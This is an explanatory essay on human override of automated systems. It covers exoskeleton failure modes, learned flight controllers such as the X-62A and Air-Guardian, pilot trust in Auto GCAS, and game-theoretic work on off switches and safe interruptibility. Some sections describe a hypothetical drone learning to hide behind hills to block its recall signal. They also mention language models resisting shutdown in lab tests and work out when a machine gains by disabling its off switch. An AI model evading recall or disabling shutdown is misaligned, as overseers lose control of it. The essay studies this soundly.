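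Both users in that simulation were computer-generated, and the unskilled one produced random commands. In a separate experiment, 27 people tried to balance a virtual pendulum through a robot strong enough to overpower them. Performance improved faster in training with the filter. Neither test shows how it would feel to have an action rejected in a suit, where blocking it means holding the wearer's leg against their own muscles.

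### What the suit does to attention

A wearer can intervene only after noticing that something is wrong, and walking in a suit may take up some of the attention needed to notice. Researchers at MIT, the research organisation Draper and the University of Massachusetts Lowell tested this with 12 military members on a simulated patrol. According to MIT News' *Movement-enhancing exoskeletons may impair decision making*, the men carried packs weighing up to 80 pounds (36 kg) over an obstacle course while trying to follow a leader at a set distance. They also pressed a button on a mock rifle when a light came on and answered radio calls. They did this wearing a powered rigid knee exoskeleton, wearing the same exoskeleton unpowered, and without it.

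Seven of the 12 reacted significantly more slowly to the lights with the powered suit than without it, and tended to miss some lights. Draper's *Humanizing Exoskeletons for Soldiers, Workers and Paraplegics* reports slower reactions in eight, without saying whether each difference was significant. The men were also worse at keeping their distance in the suit. Both counts compare the powered suit with no suit, so they don't separate the effect of the motors from that of the frame's weight and stiffness. A few men performed just as well in the suit, and the researchers did not know why.

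Until walking in an exoskeleton becomes automatic, the wearer has less attention left for noticing when the suit gets a step wrong. Wearers interviewed for *Sensemaking, adaptation and agency in human-exoskeleton synchrony* described having to think about movements as simple as walking. In *An outdoor dual-task study on cognitive-motor interference during exoskeleton-assisted walking*, people gave fewer correct answers on a second task and reported more mental effort when they walked in an exoskeleton. Their answers improved between the first and third trials, so practice may help.

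### A full-body suit and the military programmes

The tested machine closest to a hardsuit is an early prototype of the Sarcos Guardian XO, which weighed 110 kg and had 16 powered movements across the arms, trunk and legs. Its "Get-Out-Of-The-Way" control used force and torque sensors to follow the wearer and amplify their effort.

In *Human Gait During Level Walking With an Occupational Whole-Body Powered Exoskeleton* (2021), Kim, Srinivasan and colleagues tested the exoskeleton independently of the manufacturer, though company staff helped to operate it. Five healthy men trained in three to five sessions and then walked along a 10-metre track. They averaged 0.57 metres per second in the suit and 1.11 without it. Their leg muscles worked harder in the suit, and most of the muscle activity came later in the step. The suit was designed to keep out of the way and did not take control from its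 wearers, but it still hindered them. Later versions may do better, because the prototype had limited ankle power and was not tuned for particular tasks. The walking test also provides little evidence about lifting.

Armies are interested in exoskeletons mainly because soldiers carry heavy loads. US Army loads typically range from 22.7 to 31.7 kg, according to *Effects of an active ankle exoskeleton on the walking biomechanics*. The most ambitious project was TALOS, a powered armoured suit that US Special Operations Command began developing in 2013 and abandoned as a combat suit in 2019.

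Farris, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic literature review of evidence for the use of assistive exoskeletons*, asked serving British personnel where suits would help most. For patrols, the personnel prioritized carrying loads over long distances, particularly in mountains. For support work, they suggested tasks such as lifting missiles onto helicopters. Their review of 54 studies found promising evidence for load carrying, lifting and tool use, but also large gaps between what suits could do and what the military would need.

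Those two uses also carry different risks if the suit fails. A mechanic wears it briefly near a power supply and can then take it off. A soldier on patrol may be hours from help when the battery fails, and then has to carry the suit as well as the pack.

More recent publications still describe trials and possible roles. *Current State, Needs, and Opportunities for Wearable Robots in Military Medical Rehabilitation* describes how suits might increase soldiers' endurance and reduce strain. In *The impact of a commercial lower extremity exoskeleton on metabolic load*, Sefton, Neal and colleagues (2025) report a pilot trial in which nine volunteers carrying 30% of their body weight walked on a treadmill with and without a powered ankle exoskeleton. Trials this small can show whether a suit saves effort, but they can't measure how often it fails dangerously.

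### How a suit could fail its wearer

The Virginia Tech suit's software is documented to have locked out a wearer, but its designers intended the lockout, the test took place on a stand, and a firm push ended it. The laboratory studies can't establish whether a suit's software has ever trapped a wearer in ordinary use, so the evidence would have to come from accident reports and recall notices. The mechanics of these suits and the record of other machines show how it could happen.

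A powered suit may misread its wearer's intent. A wearer who stumbles may brace or grab at something, and a suit that responds to force could amplify that movement. The nearest evidence comes from robot arms, where software assigned high confidence to the wrong goal and overrode a user who was steering correctly. The same error in a suit would push the wearer's own limb towards the wrong place.

If a foot sensor stuck at zero on the hip exoskeleton that Young and colleagues tested, the software would mistake the gait phase, treat the leg as swinging and switch off the pistons, which would be harmless. In a heavy suit that holds up its own weight, the same error could release the knee of the leg the wearer was standing on. Aircraft are only an analogy, but on Qantas 72 a working actuator also carried out a harmful command because of false data.

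A jammed gear or a brake that closes at the wrong moment can lock a joint and stop the leg halfway through its swing. If the knee can't bend, the foot may catch the ground while the body is still moving forward. Software can't free a jammed gear, so the wearer would need a mechanical release.

*Power loss in mid-stride.* The motors stop supplying torque, and what happens next depends on how the designers built the joints.

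### Limp, locked or slowly yielding joints

Suppose an 80 kg wearer in a 110 kg suit stands on one leg, with the knee bent so that their combined weight acts 15 cm behind the joint. The knee has to supply

$$190 \times 9.8 \times 0.15 \approx 280\ \text{Nm}$$

When the wearer's knee is bent, the powered suit supplies most of the torque needed to hold up the weight. If the joint goes limp, the wearer must supply all of it, and many healthy adults can't produce that much torque with one knee. When the leg is straight, the weight passes almost through the joint, so the wearer needs very little torque to stay up. The same failure could therefore be harmless at one point in a step and cause a fall a moment later.

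| After a failure, the joint | Reasonably safe when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Goes limp | The leg is swinging, or the suit is light enough to carry | A bent leg is supporting the weight |
| Locks | Both feet are on the ground and the wearer is balanced | The leg is swinging, or the wearer has begun to fall |
| Yields slowly | A loaded leg is bending and can lower the wearer | The leg has to move fast to recover from a stumble |

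Locking the joints of a heavy suit keeps the frame standing, but a wearer who has already lost balance can't step or crouch and falls like a pole. The top of a uniform 1.8-metre pole, tipping from upright about its base, hits the ground at about 7.3 metres per second, compared with 5.9 for an object dropped from the same height. If the arms lock too, the wearer can't use them to break the fall.

A slowly yielding joint would lower the wearer instead. Connecting an electric motor's windings together makes the motor resist turning in proportion to its speed, without any power supply. If the joint resists with 280 Nm for each radian per second, the knee would bend at one radian per second under the 280 Nm load and take about a second and a half to bend 90 degrees.

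In a normal step, though, a swinging knee can reach about five radians per second. The same joint would resist that movement with 1,400 Nm, which would feel like a lock to the wearer. The resistance therefore needs to be high when the leg bears weight and low when it swings, and software that has just failed can't be relied on to switch between them. Some artificial knees use a brake that body weight applies mechanically. A suit could use one too, though it would have to work under a much heavier load.

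The arms need a separate choice. A limp arm can drop its load on the wearer or somebody nearby, and a locked arm can pin a person against a wall. Letting the arm yield slowly avoids a sudden drop, but only works if there is room below for the load to descend.

### Torque limits, stops and quick release

A torque limit that the wearer can overpower, like the force cap on a robot's handle, works for light exoskeletons such as the 21 Nm hip frame. But a suit limited to 21 Nm could supply only a small part of the 280 Nm in the example above. A load-carrying hardsuit therefore has to be stronger than its wearer at some joints. At those joints, the wearer can push back only to signal the software or to turn an unpowered motor.

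Gears often make even an unpowered motor hard to turn. Seen from the joint, a motor's inertia grows with the square of the gear ratio:

$$J_{joint} = N^2 J_{motor}$$

A motor rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg m² behind a 100:1 gear adds 1 kg m² of inertia at the knee, roughly three times that of an adult's lower leg and foot. A 10:1 gear adds only 0.01 kg m², but the motor then has to produce ten times as much torque to deliver the same torque at the knee. A joint that is easy to turn backwards, or backdriveable, helps the wearer most once the power is off, but it doesn't let the wearer overpower a strong motor that is still driving the wrong way.

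A solid mechanical stop can keep a knee from bending backwards whatever the software commands, provided the suit's joint lines up with the wearer's. It does not prevent a violent movement within the normal range. The Virginia Tech controller also limits joint angles, but within the same optimisation that chooses the motion, so a fault there could remove the limit.

The wearer's last resort is to get out of the suit. A quick release must open under load and without power, and the wearer must be able to reach it even if the suit's arms have locked. For a light frame, a strap that opens with one pull may be enough. Opening the straps of a 110 kg suit in mid-stride could drop the wearer or bring the frame down on them, so the suit must first settle into a stable position, or someone outside must support it.

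## Learned controllers and the incentive to keep control

Most of the machines described so far follow written rules. A learned controller's behaviour comes from training, so engineers can't easily predict what it will do in situations the training did not cover. An operator may also be unable to tell a mistake from a good move that no human would have made.

### What training leaves open

Suppose engineers train a controller to turn an aircraft's nose into a crosswind, using examples at 0, 5 and 10 knots. In this invented case, the right correction is one degree per knot. Both of these formulas fit the examples perfectly:

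$$y = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = x + \frac{x(x-5)(x-10)}{100}$$

The two formulas never differ by more than half a degree between 0 and 10 knots, so tests in that range would barely distinguish them. At 20 knots, the first gives 20 degrees and the second gives 50. A neural network has far more adjustable numbers than either formula, so many different networks can fit the same training data and still disagree outside it.

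Testing alone is an impractical way to prove that a learned controller is safe. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) note in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* that proving an autonomous controller safe by traditional methods could take hundreds of billions of hours. By a simple calculation, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in a billion hours. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would take 1,000 years to log that time, and retraining the controller could restart the count.

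In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), people landed a simulated spacecraft with and without a learned copilot. The copilot helped them avoid crashing, but they found it somewhat inconsistent and too aggressive in steadying the craft, which slowed the descent. Even in this simple game, a player who sees the craft hover can't easily tell whether the copilot is preventing a crash or wasting time.

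### The X-62A and its safety pilots

The X-62A, the modified F-16 that carried the Guardrails filter, is also the best-known aircraft to have flown under learned control. AI agents flew it on 12 test flights in December 2022, according to AFRL. Some agents fought simulated opponents beyond visual range, and others fought them in close-range dogfights. DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency behind the dogfighting programme, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

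AI agents had won five out of five simulated dogfights against human pilots. However, Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) notes that their developers had not yet trained them to follow safety guidelines. Training an agent to win doesn't teach it to keep a safe distance unless its developers also train it to do that.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. Edwards Air Force Base says the tests began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart, too little time for a safety pilot to assess a strange manoeuvre and correct it. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, so the flights did not all test the same system.

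Rule-based limits make such tests possible. The Air Current describes "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the jet and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, called the experience of a trip "disconcerting", because things still seem to be going wrong at first and then slowly improve. He said the trips protect the aircraft very well and that each test was no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

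The safety pilot can also disconnect the agent directly. According to Calspan's *X-62A completes first successful VSS flight*, the test system runs alongside the original flight control computer, so a working controller remains once the agent is off. The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024) reports that safety pilots did not need to disconnect the agent during the 2023 dogfights.

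Hobbs and colleagues analysed a hypothetical test, on either the X-62A or a Learjet, that shows how these protections fit together. A neural network would fly the test aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft:

1. The network proposes a command.
2. A rule-based safety filter changes the command if it would cause a collision or take the aircraft across a geofence.
3. If the aircraft leaves a reduced flight envelope, safety trips switch off both the network and the filter, and the aircraft's normal handling returns.
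4. The safety pilot can take control at any time.

The flights would be only by day, in clear weather and away from other traffic. The reduced envelope leaves the pilot room to recover after a trip. The last three protections work without anyone having to predict or explain the network's behaviour. But the filter and the trips can catch only what engineers thought to limit. If the network followed the wrong aircraft while staying within every limit, the safety pilot would be the only protection and would have to recognise the mistake.

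The tests have since become more realistic. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticised the X-62A for lacking real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. The Air Force addressed the lack of sensors in April 2026, when AI agents used live infrared data to make 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Another programme that month tested an outside developer's agent and stronger rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users (EIN Presswire, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). By July, the Air Force had begun piloted flights and autonomy tests with other modified F-16s that AI agents can fly (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*).

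### Merlin Pilot

Merlin Labs, a US start-up, is developing software to fly existing aircraft alongside a human pilot. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a 2026 demonstration in a Cessna Caravan, a small single-engine aircraft. The software answered a mock air traffic controller's instructions over the radio in a synthetic voice. When test pilot Matt Diamond said "Authorize", the aircraft turned to a new course. The software later flew the approach to touchdown in a slight crosswind. CNN mentions a language-processing model but does not specify whether the software that moves the controls is also learned.

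The spoken approval corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts if the person agrees. This gives Diamond authority over the plan, but he can't approve each small movement of the controls near the runway. If the software made a mistake there, he would have to notice it and take over.

Merlin says it has made hundreds of test flights, but the FAA has not yet certified the system. In 2024, US Special Operations Command awarded the company a contract worth up to $105 million to put it on the C-130J, a military transport. The aim is certified autonomy that allows a smaller crew (Airforce Technology, *Merlin advances C-130J autonomy programme with successful PDR*). Merlin announced in June 2026 that it had completed the critical design review (Singsit, 2026, *Merlin, USSOCOM complete CDR for C-130J autonomy programme*). In November it received another $8.9 million,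 with ground tests and flight demonstrations on the C-130J still to come (Ryan, 2026, *Merlin Receives $8.9 Million for C-130J Autonomous Flight Program*).

Jason Ambrosi, head of the Air Line Pilots Association, a union with over 79,000 US and Canadian members, told CNN that AI should support pilots, not replace them. He called two well-trained, rested pilots the most important safety feature on every airline flight. Merlin's chief executive, Matthew George, replies that fully pilotless passenger flights are far off and that the company wants to put AI alongside human pilots, but he also argues that human error still causes 80% of aviation accidents. Lockheed Martin argues that delegating complex tasks to AI lets fighter pilots concentrate on tactics.

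Ambrosi and George agree that AI can support a pilot but disagree about whether it can eventually replace the second pilot. The 80% figure doesn't settle this, because it includes the accidents people cause but not the ones they prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that pilots cause four of the five accidents in some period and save 20 other flights from equipment failures. If a machine made none of the pilots' errors but saved only 15 of those flights, there would be six accidents instead of five. The union has an interest in protecting its members' jobs and Merlin has an interest in selling its system, but neither interest is evidence of how many flights a machine would save.

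Mykel Kochenderfer, who researches autonomous systems at Stanford University, told CNN that newer AI systems could handle a wider range of unexpected situations than traditional automation. He called this promising for safety but said the industry still had much work to do to strengthen the technology and earn trust.

### Air-Guardian

MIT's Air-Guardian takes control without asking the pilot, using the pilot's gaze to decide when. Yin, Chahine and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*, trained its neural network to imitate two hours of expert flying in a simulator. The system works as follows:

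1. The network receives an image of the scene and calculates its own flight command.
2. Another calculation produces a saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of the image influenced that command.
3. An eye tracker measures where the pilot is looking.
4. If the pilot's gaze is close to the centre of the saliency map, the pilot keeps control. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the network takes over.

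(The paper's formula reverses this comparison, but its text and experiment follow the version given here.) The system combines a learned network with a hand-written rule for switching control.

Six people without training in the task flew a simulated aircraft through a canyon, ten times with the guardian and ten times without. With the guardian, their collision rate fell from 46% to 23%, a statistically significant difference. Yin and colleagues chose untrained people because the guardian had so little training that it was no better than a professional pilot. The result therefore supports using the guardian to help beginners in this simulator, but does not support letting it override airline crews.

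Earlier systems intervene once the aircraft nears a dangerous state, but tracking the pilot's gaze could reveal distraction sooner. However, where a pilot looks is weak evidence of whether the pilot is right. A pilot who glances at another aircraft that the network has missed could lose control to the machine just when that glance matters most. A disoriented pilot could also look at the right spot, steer the wrong way and keep control.

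The centre of a saliency map can also be misleading. If half the weight is on an obstacle at the left and half on a waypoint at the right, the centre lies between them, where there may be nothing. Yin and colleagues chose a network that tends to highlight the goal, and warn that other networks would need extra criteria. Pilots also need to know when control has changed. General Aviation News (2023) reports feedback that a bar or similar indicator might show more intuitively when the guardian takes over.

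### Faults and incentives

In all the lockouts described so far, the machine blocked the operator because of its rules, its data or a mechanical limit. On Qantas 72, the computers acted on a false angle-of-attack reading. They had no goal that the captain's input threatened, and a correct reading would have ended the conflict.

A machine can also block a person while every part works correctly, if its objective favours staying in control. Suppose a drone earns one point for each kilometre it surveys, and its operator sometimes sends it home early, which lowers its score. If the drone discovers during training that flying behind a hill blocks the recall signal, it may learn to fly behind hills. It can learn this without a wish to survive or any concept of an operator, because the route earns more points. Engineers can't fix this behaviour with a better sensor, as they could a sensor fault,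 because the sensor would only help the drone find hills.

None of the evidence from the X-62A, Merlin Pilot or Air-Guardian shows a learned controller resisting a takeover. Some language models have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests, but a flight controller that can only command pitch, roll and thrust has fewer ways to resist. The X-62A's disconnect is also outside the learned agent, so the agent can't block it. The remaining risk is indirect. If a takeover by the safety pilot lowered an agent's score in training, the agent might learn to fly in a way that looks normal instead of flying safely.

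### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses game theory to analyse when a machine's objective would favour leaving its off switch working. The machine tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It moves first and can switch itself off, act without letting the person stop it, or propose the action and let the person decide.

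Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The average value of acting at once is

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2$$

Switching off is worth 0. If the machine defers to a person who always judges correctly, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one:

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

Deferring is therefore worth 4 more than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad, because the person's decision gives the machine information it lacks. A switch tripped at random by lightning gives no such information. If it stopped half of all actions, good and bad alike, leaving it connected would be worth only 1, and the machine would do better to disable it.

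People also make mistakes. If the person judges correctly with probability $p$, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

$$0.6 \times 10p + 0.4 \times (-10)(1-p) = 10p - 4$$

| Chance that the person is right | Value of deferring | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 | Defer |
| 0.8 | 4 | Defer |
| 0.6 | 2 | Defer or act |
| 0.5 | 1 | Act |
| 0.3 | −1 | Act |

If the operator's reliability, $p$, is below 0.6, the machine does better by acting without permission. That threshold equals the machine's own confidence, $q$, that the action is good. When the possible gain and loss are equal, acting is worth $10(2q-1)$ and deferring is worth $10(p+q-1)$. So for any $q$ above one half, the machine does better by deferring only if the operator is more reliable than it believes itself to be ($p > q$).

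Overconfidence therefore removes the incentive to defer. Suppose the true chance that the action is good is 0.6, but a faulty sensor leads the machine to calculate 0.99. It would then override a person who is right 95% of the time, even though acting would be worth 2 on average and deferring would be worth 5.5.

### A tired or disoriented pilot

In this example, a tired pilot who still judges correctly 80% of the time should keep the final decision, but a disoriented pilot who is right only 30% of the time should not, because deferring to that pilot is worse even than switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler can't judge its driving.

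The machine rarely knows whether its pilot is fit or disoriented. Suppose a fit pilot is right 95% of the time and a disoriented one 20%. Suppose also that wrongly overriding the fit pilot carries a loss of 3.5, and wrongly deferring to the disoriented one a loss of 4. The machine should then take control if the chance of disorientation is above about 47%. That is a low standard of proof for overriding a pilot, and it depends on the invented loss values. If an unnecessary takeover could cause a crash, the machine would need much stronger evidence.

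Delay also changes the result. If waiting for an answer lowers the payoff by 1, deferring is worth $10p - 5$, and the pilot has to be right at least 70% of the time to justify deferring. A few seconds from the ground, waiting may mean a crash, so the model can justify a brief automatic recovery like that of Auto GCAS, but not keeping control after the danger has passed, when there is time to ask.

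Switching off also has different consequences in different aircraft. On the X-62A, it restores normal handling and leaves a trained pilot in control. If an Autoland system switched off with only passengers on board, the aircraft would probably crash. The model assigns switching off a value of zero and measures every other outcome against it, so the same action can be worth far more on the Autoland aircraft than on the X-62A.

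### Replies to the model

The original paper models human error with a formula in which people mostly err when little is at stake, but a disoriented pilot can be confidently wrong in an emergency. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original's assumptions about belief and error typically unrealistic, and works out the machine's best choice for any pattern of belief or error. This model is more general, but someone still has to estimate how a particular pilot errs.

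In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a person who sends the machine a possibly costly message about their preferences. They also allow for people who reason imperfectly or can't rank two outcomes. In their model, the machine still leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants, though this uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will defer.

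Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also find that a machine made more uncertain than its evidence warrants is easier to correct but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They acknowledge that in their game the machine can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. An aircraft has many other sources of information, including sensors that have given flight computers false readings in the past.

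The original game has one decision rather than the thousands a flight involves. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends it to many steps, and at each step the machine either acts alone or asks for oversight. The incentive to ask comes from rewards the machine learns, not from built-in uncertainty about what the person wants. This is closer to how developers train real controllers, but safety then depends on which rewards they choose, as it did with the drone that flew behind hills.

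### Safe interruptibility

The off-switch game concerns what a machine does once it has an objective. Interruptions can also distort what a machine learns during training. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) treats the off switch as an interruption that forces the machine to change its behaviour. If there are limits on how often interruptions occur, some learning methods still find the best behaviour for their reward, as they would without interruptions.

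Suppose a drone can earn 10 points by flying through a valley or 6 by going around it. During training, the operator turns it back at the valley entrance half the time, which earns it nothing. Two common learning methods would draw different conclusions:

- One learns from what happened next. It values the valley at an average of 5 points, so the drone goes around and avoids the place where people interrupt it.
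- The other learns from the best action available next, whether or not the drone took it. It still values the valley at 10 points, so the interruptions don't change the route.

The second method, called off-policy learning, gives the drone no reason to avoid its operator. But the drone also learns nothing from being stopped, even if the operator turned it back because the valley was dangerous. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a stop is evidence that the action was bad.

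Developers need the network to learn from some takeovers and not from others. In the test that Hobbs and colleagues analysed, the safety pilot takes over if another aircraft strays too close, and the network should not learn from this to avoid that part of the sky. But if the pilot takes over because the network flew too near the lead aircraft, the network should learn to keep its distance. The control signal is the same in both cases, so someone has to record why the pilot intervened.

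## How operators come to trust a system that can override them

A safety pilot's decision to take over from a machine depends partly on how much the pilot trusts it. Lyons and colleagues define trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, which may be a machine. A pilot flying low in a fighter jet with Auto GCAS, a system that pulls the jet up by itself, is vulnerable because the system might fail to act when it should or act when it should not.

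### Trust, liking and use

People can rely on a system they dislike. In the robot-arm experiment by Javdani and colleagues, users finished faster with the more helpful software but felt less in control. Accepting a system is also different from relying on it. A pilot may accept Auto GCAS because the squadron wants it switched on, without ever relying on it.

How pilots use the system is also an uncertain guide to whether they trust it. A pilot who leaves it on may have forgotten it, and one who switches it off for a particular exercise may trust it completely on other flights. Assessing trust therefore requires both a questionnaire and a record of what pilots do with the switch, since the record doesn't show their reasons.

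In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described two ways reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, or for a purpose its designers did not intend. Disuse is rejecting or neglecting automation that would have helped. In a 2004 review, Lee and See treated trust as a guide to reliance and made appropriate reliance the goal. On that view, trust is best when it is calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do.

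Operators can therefore be right to have little trust in a system. US airliners had to carry a ground-proximity warning system from 1974, but it could detect only the terrain directly beneath the aircraft, not a mountain ahead. Pilots did not fully trust it at first, according to *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2025). Persuading them to trust it more would have made them less safe. In the 1990s, engineers responded to that doubt with a version that could detect terrain ahead.

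### Fifteen test pilots

Lee and See had found little research on how culture and organisations affect trust in machines. Auto GCAS offered a chance to study this because it takes control from pilots, whose profession values self-reliance. According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, Nhut Ho of California State University, Northridge, led the research from 2012 to 2014, as the system neared service.

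In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied 15 experimental test pilots. The 14 men and one woman were aged 28 to 65 and had a median of two and a half years' experience with Auto GCAS. They filled in an online questionnaire and then gave interviews of about 20 to 60 minutes. The researchers also watched test missions and joined pilots at conferences and meals. They used grounded theory, which meant looking for patterns in this material before forming hypotheses. Lyons and colleagues appear to have used the same 15 interviews, so the two papers count as one body of evidence.

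The lack of nuisance activations did the most to build pilots' trust in Auto GCAS. The system takes over only when about 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would come too late, and the pilots said it did not act sooner than they would have pulled up themselves. They also trusted it because they had seen it work repeatedly in tests and because the recovery was familiar from their training. A familiar movement is probably easier to tell from a malfunction. A display cue that showed when a takeover was coming helped too.

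Some of the pilots' trust in Auto GCAS came from trust in people. Most of the pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers and managers, and some said this had raised their trust in the system before they flew it. The pilots were also more willing to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it. Relying on other people is sensible for pilots who can't inspect the software, but it makes their trust depend on reputation, which may be wrong. After an aircraft crashed, there was a rumour that Auto GCAS did not work, although that aircraft did not carry the system. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto GCAS when they had flown with something else.

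Eleven pilots also marked their initial and final trust on a graph, against how capable they thought the system was. A diagonal line represented ideal trust. Most pilots began below the line and ended just below it, which the researchers attribute to a healthy scepticism that test pilots learn in training. The graph is weaker evidence than it looks that trust matched the system's actual capability, because the pilots rated both trust and capability themselves. A pilot who greatly overestimated the system and trusted it accordingly would still have landed on the line.

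Niedober, Ho and colleagues asked pilots and 15 engineers how much automation they would be comfortable with on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, they report that 65% of the pilots and 80% of the engineers chose level 7, at which the computer acts first and then informs the person. But level 7 doesn't specify how the pilot gets control back, so the answers don't show that pilots would accept a system they could not override.

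The interviews also contained early signs of both disuse and misuse. Several pilots said Auto GCAS would be good for their colleagues but they would not need it themselves. A pilot who believes that has little reason to tolerate even one unnecessary activation. Three of the 15 said the system would change how they flew, and one said he had flown lower more comfortably with it.

These pilots had helped to test Auto GCAS, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them favourable to it. One of the researchers, Mark Skoog, had also worked on the system. Because there was no comparison group, the interviews can show what pilots believe made them trust the system, but not what would have happened if, for example, it had acted half a second earlier.

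### Squadron pilots

Researchers later surveyed 142 operational F-16 pilots online, who had not necessarily helped develop Auto GCAS, about their attitudes to it and a range of psychological factors. Trust was related to the pilots' characteristics, to what they had learned about the system and to the situation, broadly as earlier research had suggested.

Only about 12% of these pilots, roughly 17 people, reported ever having had an activation. The others had formed their opinion from training, colleagues and many flights on which the system did nothing. Those flights are good evidence that Auto GCAS rarely interferes, but no evidence that it will pull up in time, because it never had to.

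Another analysis, also of a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, found that those who considered the system useful tended strongly to report using it. Ease of use mattered less, and mainly through its link with usefulness. This fits the pattern in the interviews, since a system that acts by itself requires very little effort from its user. But a survey taken once can't show whether pilots use the system because they find it useful or call it useful because they already leave it on.

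In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. They asked how the pilots' opinions had formed and changed, how well they understood the system, what stories they had heard and whether they now flew differently. They concluded that pilots generally received Auto GCAS well and trusted it appropriately. Reports of saved lives helped build that trust, and scepticism gave way as the system proved reliable. The researchers were surprised that activations had not damaged the system's reputation.

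When the system pulls a jet up and saves its pilot, the save is unusually persuasive because the pilot can tell the rest of the squadron what happened. These accounts are a selective record, though, because pilots who hear them may never learn how often the system nearly failed or was unavailable.

Pilots also tended to blame faults on hardware instead of on Auto GCAS itself. That protects their trust in the system, and they may often be right. But it can hide a weakness in the software, which has to handle hardware faults safely. After Qantas 72, a pilot who blamed only the faulty sensor unit would have trusted the flight computers too much.

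### A cue that can become a gauge

The test pilots disagreed about the display cue more than about anything else in Auto GCAS. The cue is a pair of arrowheads that meet at the moment the system takes over. Supporters said it kept pilots aware of an approaching takeover and gave them a chance to recover first. Opponents feared that pilots would use the gap between the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they could fly.

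Most pilots who check whether a new system works as designed wanted the arrowheads off by default, while most who check whether it suits front-line units wanted them on. Koltai and colleagues suggest that squadron pilots may not need the cue if test pilots have used it to calibrate their trust during development. That is hard to accept, because one pilot's calibration doesn't pass to another. Squadron pilots have seen far fewer activations than test pilots, which is a reason to give them more information about what the system is doing.

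Suppose Auto GCAS prevents 98% of the ground collisions that would otherwise happen, the most its developers aimed for. If pilots responded by flying lower, they would have to get into 50 times as many such emergencies before as many of them died in ground collisions as without the system. If flying lower led to situations in which the system worked only 80% of the time, five times as many would be enough. The designers based the 98% on past accidents, in which pilots were not relying on the system to stop them from descending too far. Flying lower also brings risks that Auto GCAS does nothing about, such as birds and enemy fire.

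Ho and colleagues found that in service, too, the cue could change how pilots fly. Interviews can't establish whether pilots descended, or by how much. Koltai and colleagues had proposed a simulator experiment that could, in which some pilots fly with the arrowheads and others without, and researchers compare their altitudes with a baseline.

Engineers could also show the cue only once the takeover begins. The cue would still explain the sudden pull, and pilots couldn't use it as a gauge, but they would lose the chance to act first. Removing a cue that pilots already use can also hurt their performance. In the sidestick experiments at Delft, pilots who had trained with force guidance flew worse as soon as the researchers switched it off.

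### More automation and harder recoveries

Auto GCAS leaves the flying to the pilot until the last moment, so pilots keep practising. An autopilot may fly for hours, and its operator can lose skill and lose track of the situation. The best-known evidence on this is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the automation did more of a given function, or that it went beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions.

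They used Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Tau is +1 if performance improves with every increase in automation and −1 if performance worsens with every increase. If three designs rank in the expected order except that two adjacent ones are swapped, two of the three pairs agree and one does not, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with more automation |
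|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| The operator's awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to help while it worked and to make recovery harder when it stopped. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. Tau describes only the ordering, so the figures don't measure the harm in seconds or errors. The original experiments rarely reported effect sizes.

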